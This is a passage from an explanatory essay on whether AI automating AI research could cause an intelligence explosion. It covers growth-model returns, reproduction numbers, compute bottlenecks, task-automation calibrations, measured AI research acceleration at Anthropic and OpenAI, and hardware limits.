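The available data don't measure this directly. The vision estimate concerns the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson note that in one study of image recognition, training and running efficiency doubled at nearly the same rate, every 16 and 15 months respectively. Software progress also differs between tasks and between small and large systems. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation,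 multiplies computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute". According to its documentation, this reduces progress in algorithms to a single dimension and doesn't capture how improvements vary with the scale of computation.

**The growth model assumes that research labor causes the progress.** But computing power grew during the same years, and researchers used it for experiments, so part of the improvement may be due to hardware. The chess estimate shows how hard it is to separate labor from hardware. It measures research input by the number of tests that computers ran, not the number of people who thought of changes to test, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if Stockfish had many more developers but no more computers for testing.

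Erdil and colleagues also checked whether research input has any visible effect on technology. If it has none, *λ* is zero, and adding researchers won't speed up progress. For chess, they could reject this possibility fairly confidently (*p* = 0.004). But they could not rule out reverse causation, in which people put more effort into a project because it looks promising.

For the United States economy, they could not reject a *λ* of zero. Productivity and research effort had both risen so steadily since 1948 that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling *λ* and *β* apart. The estimate that productivity rises by about a third of a doubling for each doubling of research effort is fairly reliable if one already believes that research drives productivity, but the data alone give little reason to believe that. This weakens part of the evidence that ideas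 get harder to find, and it equally weakens predictions of an explosion that rely on such data.

### A reproduction number for AI research

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each infected person infects on average. Above 1, the outbreak grows, and below 1, it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

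reproduction number = *χ* · *a* / *σ*

The quantity *a* measures how strongly a small gain in AI's ability could raise the productivity of later research. *χ* is the fraction of this effect that gets through evaluation, training and deployment into the next system, and *σ* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. As with Yudkowsky's *k*, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles if the number combining these three quantities is above 1, and its effect fades if it is below 1.

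This is the growth model's condition applied at a single point. Suppose AI does all the research and we measure its ability by the logarithm of *A*. Then *a* is *λ* and *σ* is *β*, so if the whole gain reaches the next system, the reproduction number equals *r*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, a 1% improvement in software raises research productivity by about 0.6%, while the greater difficulty of further improvements lowers it by about 0.5%. The net gain is about 0.1%, and the reproduction number is 1.2. If only 80% of the gain reaches the next system, because some of the AI's ideas fail in testing or never get used, the reproduction number falls to 0.96 and the feedback no longer sustains itself.

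In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the research budget makes everything happen faster but doesn't change the reproduction number, which measures the strength of the feedback. Rapid progress therefore doesn't show that the number is above 1. The number can also be above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, because amplification is slow near the threshold.

Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement affects later research. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a small lead can grow by at most about 20% per development cycle, however large the research budget. At two cycles a year, this is 44% a year. With any fixed delay, technology can't become infinite in a finite time, because the research done in each cycle depends on systems that already existed when the cycle began. The deadline of 15 times the first doubling time therefore assumes that every improvement takes effect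 at once.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number rises slightly above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches the level chosen to stand for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across many tasks. The system still reaches that level in 12.9 years, compared with 24 without feedback. In another scenario, the number never reaches 1, and the feedback still saves almost three years. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the rate at which progress gets harder for illustration, so these are not forecasts.

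Several laboratories can also pass the threshold together even if none passes it alone. Suppose that each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work and gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. An equal advance at both then leads to a new advance 1.1 times as large at each, so the feedback sustains itself. An estimate of *r* for one company might not capture this, because part of the company's progress comes from research elsewhere.

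Burtsev's quantities can be measured in principle, but existing data don't separate them. To measure the feedback, researchers could give similar teams successive versions of an AI and compare how much each version speeds up their work. They would also have to record how many of the resulting ideas make it into the next system. To measure *σ*, they would need to know how much harder each improvement is than the last when the researchers and their tools stay the same.

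## Scarce compute and unautomated research tasks

In the simplest version of the growth model, research depends only on labor, so a thousand extra AI researchers speed up progress even if no chips are left to test their ideas. There is also no part of the work that has to wait for a human. Dropping either assumption adds a condition to the requirement that *r* be above 1.

### Whether labor can replace compute

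Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, make research effort depend on two inputs, cognitive labor *L* and the computing power *K* that researchers use for experiments:

*F* = (*γ* · *K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*) · *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

Here *γ* is the weight on compute and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. This *σ* is unrelated to the one in Burtsev's reproduction number. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* · *L*^(1−*γ*). In the table, both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, then labor grows while compute stays the same.

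| *σ* | Effort with 100 times the labor | Effort with a million times the labor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | About 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers and that hardware stays fixed. Better algorithms let a company run more copies of the AI on the same chips, so labor grows but compute for experiments does not. In the notation of the growth model, where *λ* measures how well research effort adds up and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find, an explosion has these requirements:

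- If *σ* is above 1, *λ* must be greater than *β*, which is the familiar condition that *r* be above 1.
- If *σ* is 1, (1−*γ*)*λ* must be greater than *β*. With equal weights, *r* must be above 2.
- If *σ* is below 1, *β* must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

The last requirement is strict because research effort has a limit, so progress can keep speeding up only if the research itself gets easier. If it did, a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

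Research effort can still increase greatly before compute limits it, even when *σ* is below 1. With equal weights, it can at most double when *σ* is 0.5, but it can grow up to 512-fold when *σ* is 0.9.

### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. Under this assumption, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company should use *σ*% more compute per employee.

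Their first specification gives a *σ* of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee. With hardware fixed, compute would not prevent an explosion, and the outcome would still depend on *r*.

The second specification replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If research compute and the largest training runs both grow tenfold, this number stays the same. The estimate of *σ* is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, companies need researchers and experiments in fixed proportion, so extra AI researchers on fixed hardware would add nothing.

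The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages as training runs grew rapidly. Companies bought far more compute per employee as it got cheaper, which looks like substitution. But they also spent a growing share of their money on compute as experiments got more expensive, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without the experiments.

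The data are too weak to choose between the two specifications. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second specification, is constant throughout the data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from sources such as job postings.

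The first specification has better data but fails a test. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change *σ*, yet *σ* falls from 2.58 to about zero. The estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of compute, and one alternative gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which changes the requirement for an explosion from *λ* > *β* to a negative *β*. Even at 0.89, research effort could grow about 325-fold before reaching its limit, assuming equal weights.

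Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure *σ*. Researchers could give similar teams the same problem and randomly vary their AI labor while holding their compute fixed. The differences in labor would have to be large to reveal *σ*. With equal weights, doubling labor raises research effort by 47% if *σ* is 2.58 and by 33% if it is 0.5, a gap that a small trial could easily miss. A hundredfold increase multiplies effort by 35 in the first case and by 2 in the second. Such increases are impractical with human researchers but possible with copies of an AI.

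A trial would also have to vary the size of the model the teams are trying to improve. If teams with the same compute make much less progress on larger models, the second specification is closer to the truth. If good ideas found on small models still work on large ones, near-frontier experiments matter less. An AI that became steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones would, in effect, get more experiments from the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's condition for *σ* below 1 assumes that this skill doesn't improve.

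### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI can do all research and models research as many tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and interpreting results. Capability, *α*, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research output each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Compute here means the chips that run AI researchers, not the ones that run their experiments. *σ* now measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another, and Tadepalli assumes *σ* is below 1.

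If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit research output, however fast AI becomes at the others. Output can never exceed what the human staff would produce on their own, divided by (1−*α*)^(1/(1−*σ*)). With a *σ* of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, this limit is about 6 times what the staff would produce alone when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

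If only capability improves, the supply of AI labor stays the same. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to 4,000 more. Automating more tasks can bring its research capacity closer to that of 5,000 people, but never above it. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress eventually slows.

An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to be above 1:

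*r*_E = *λη*/*β*

*r*_C = *λμ*/((1−*σ*)*β*)

When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by *η*% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by *μ*%. The efficiency returns, *r*_E, are the *r* of the simpler growth model. The capability returns, *r*_C, are the number of times the limit imposed by human-only tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. For example, if *λ* is 0.6, *β* is 0.5, *η* is 1 and *σ* is 0.61, *r*_E is 1.2. With these values, if *μ* is 0.5, *r*_C is 1.54 and the explosion occurs, but if *μ* is 0.3, *r*_C is 0.92 and human-only tasks eventually slow progress.

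AI never has to automate research completely in this model. Some tasks always remain for humans, but their share has to shrink fast enough.

### The calibration

Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an *r*_E of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete public list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. The calculation runs as follows:

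1. The longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 a year on a logarithmic scale.
2. About 46% of this growth came from better software, and the rest from larger training runs. Only the software part counts if hardware is fixed, which leaves 0.89.
3. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The human-only share then shrinks 1.31 times as fast as the horizon grows, or by 1.16 a year.
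4. To sustain an explosion, it has to shrink at (1−*σ*) times the growth rate of research staff, which is 0.86 a year. The result is about 0.34 a year.

The ratio of the last two figures is *r*_C. With unrounded inputs, Tadepalli gets 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Both conditions hold at these central values, but the intervals are wide. Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws.

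The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is a share of draws, not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges for those draws to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. The data also describe past AI development, and the calculation assumes that the model's structure is correct. A true probability would have to include the chance that the model is wrong.

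The efficiency estimates show how much the choice of ranges matters. Tadepalli averages four estimates of yearly progress, 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, giving the first as much weight as the other three together. The lowest comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without certain innovations. It found that most of the gains since 2012 depended on the scale of the model, and 0.09 is the rate of progress when those gains are excluded. The simulations draw from a distribution around the average, with 95% of values between 0.42 and 2.02, so they almost never use a rate near 0.09. At that rate, *r*_E would be about 0.1, and an explosion would be impossible.

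### Whether the assumptions hold

The estimate of how much work each longer horizon automates relies on only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had included all tasks above one hour, the estimate would have dropped from 1.31 to 0.52, and the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. If extra work on one task also couldn't make up for any shortage on another (*σ* = 0), the returns would be about 0.54, and the capability condition would fail. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated this *σ* directly.

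The tasks also come from a test suite, not from a record of how AI researchers spend their time. They have a clear scope, are scored automatically, and need little outside context. METR rated them on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task had about three of these features.

A task's length is an imperfect guide to whether AI can do it. Choosing between two research directions might take a person ten minutes but determine the next six months of work. The model also counts a task as automated once AI succeeds at it half the time. That is enough when failures are easy to spot, as with code that doesn't run, but an AI that misread half of its experiments would do more harm than good if the team couldn't tell which ones it had misread. Tadepalli points out that the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time has grown just as fast, so a stricter standard would delay automation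 without changing its pace.

The most important omission is compute for experiments. The two conditions determine whether AI labor can replace human labor, not whether there are enough chips to test the resulting ideas. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, progress on fixed hardware would stall even with both returns well above 1. Counting experimental compute as a research input partly accounts for this. Total input then grows by about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, which lowers *r*_E from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the upper end of the range for this input.

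The model may also leave out a source of faster progress. If an AI judges what to study better than any human, the model counts this only as greater efficiency at that task, although better judgment might make all the other research more productive.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has tried to measure automation task by task. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how companies use their compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company produced the first figure:

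1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy whose finest level has 378 categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out the work in each category and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model rated each category on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement.

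At AL4, the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of the work from a high-level request and people only supervise. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with each category of work weighted by the staff time it takes. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but didn't do any category fully autonomously.

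The ratings come from Anthropic's own models, and the company hasn't published the task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Weighting by staff time also counts an hour of routine debugging the same as an hour spent deciding what to build.

The 26% is not the same as *α*, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, but it allows a rough comparison with Tadepalli's calibration. If only AI-led work counts as automated, the share left to humans fell from about 99% to 74% in six months. Tadepalli's central values, including the effect of larger training runs, imply a fall to about 28%. At the slower measured rate, *r*_C would be about 0.8. Six months of data can't establish whether the capability condition holds, especially since AI leading the work is a stricter standard than AI succeeding on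 half of attempts, but repeated measurements of this kind could test the condition directly.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work in mid-August, while before June it used less agent time than human time. Agent time does not measure research output, since an agent can spend hours on something that a person could do in minutes or that nobody needs. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

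Researchers at OpenAI also ran more experiments per person than in any earlier month on record, but the company's compute had grown too. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. These are the constraints in Tadepalli's model and in Whitfill and Wu's.

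Figures for code are higher but easier to misread. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a viral claim about Anthropic's staff, explaining that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This doesn't mean AI did 80% of the research. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined how work other than coding limits the gains from faster coding, the kind of bottleneck Thorstad expects. If that other work takes half of researchers' time, faster coding can at most double their output.

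### Whether research has become faster

A more direct test is whether the models themselves improve faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

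METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Globaia notes that most of the speedup came from AI helping researchers, because AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

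Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Staff surveys are a poor substitute for that evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

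The 80% estimate also depends on how one counts compute for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more compute so they can test more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that allowing for this lowers AI's share of the speedup to less than 50%. In one of Tadepalli's models, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 · compute^0.45. If AI doubled effective labor, progress would be 46% faster, or twice as fast if the company also doubled its research compute.

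The second figure is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed by definition. If a company's research sped up while it was also buying chips, that acceleration may therefore overstate how much its AI could speed up research without additional chips.

### Limits from power and bandwidth

Even an AI that needs no human help and no separate experiments has to run on physical machines. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when measurable limits on those machines rule out infinite capability within a finite time. They start from the equation

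*dI*/*dt* = *a* · *I*^*p*

where *I* is capability. If *p* is above 1, capability becomes infinite at time *I*₀^(1−*p*)/(*a*(*p*−1)), where *I*₀ is the starting level. With *p* = 2, *a* = 0.1 a year and *I*₀ = 1, this takes ten years. If *p* is 1 or less and *a* stays bounded, capability remains finite at every date, although it can still grow exponentially.

Jafari and colleagues limit the growth of capability to Φ(*I*) · *φ*(*t*). The second factor, *φ*, depends on how many bits the hardware can process each second and on the most capability that one bit can add. Usable power, memory bandwidth or input/output bandwidth, whichever is scarcest, sets the number of bits. The first factor, Φ, describes how this gain changes as the system becomes more capable.

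Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts and loses 10% in electrical conversion, and its cooling system removes four joules of heat for each joule of electricity it uses. At most 72 megawatts are then available for computing. Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at 27 °C. The data center can therefore erase at most about 2.5 × 10^28 bits per second. Real chips need far more energy per bit, so other limits will normally apply first.

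Jafari and colleagues prove that capability can't become infinite in finite time if *φ* adds up to a finite amount over any finite period and Φ grows at most roughly in proportion to *I*. A cap on power or bandwidth guarantees only the first condition. If Φ(*I*) is *I*² and *φ* stays at 0.1, the equation is the same as in the ten-year example, and capability becomes infinite even with a fixed power supply. Hardware limits therefore rule out a singularity only if a more capable system can't keep getting disproportionately more out of each bit.

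On fixed hardware, such a limit should exist for the same reason that *r* must eventually fall to zero. But data center operators can't find it by measuring power and bandwidth, because nobody knows how to measure the most capability that one bit could add.

Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating *p* from past data by comparing the rate of improvement with the level of capability. As in Chalmers's argument, the result depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability grows exponentially, *p* is 1, but it becomes 0 if we measure the same growth on a logarithmic scale.

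The proposed scale measures capability by how close a system's error rate comes to the lowest achievable one. This creates a further problem, because capability can't become infinite on such a scale, however much the hardware improves, unless the supposed minimum was set too high. For example, if the initial error is three times the minimum, capability starts at 0 and can never exceed the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

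The framework also covers growing hardware. The total feedback is then the feedback from better algorithms plus a contribution from each resource. Suppose the algorithmic part of *p* is 0.8, a 1% increase in compute speeds up improvement by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability leads the company to acquire 0.6% more compute. The total is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1, which is above the threshold even though the algorithmic part alone is below it. However, power and bandwidth limit how much compute the company can use, so they would have to keep growing at the same pace as compute.
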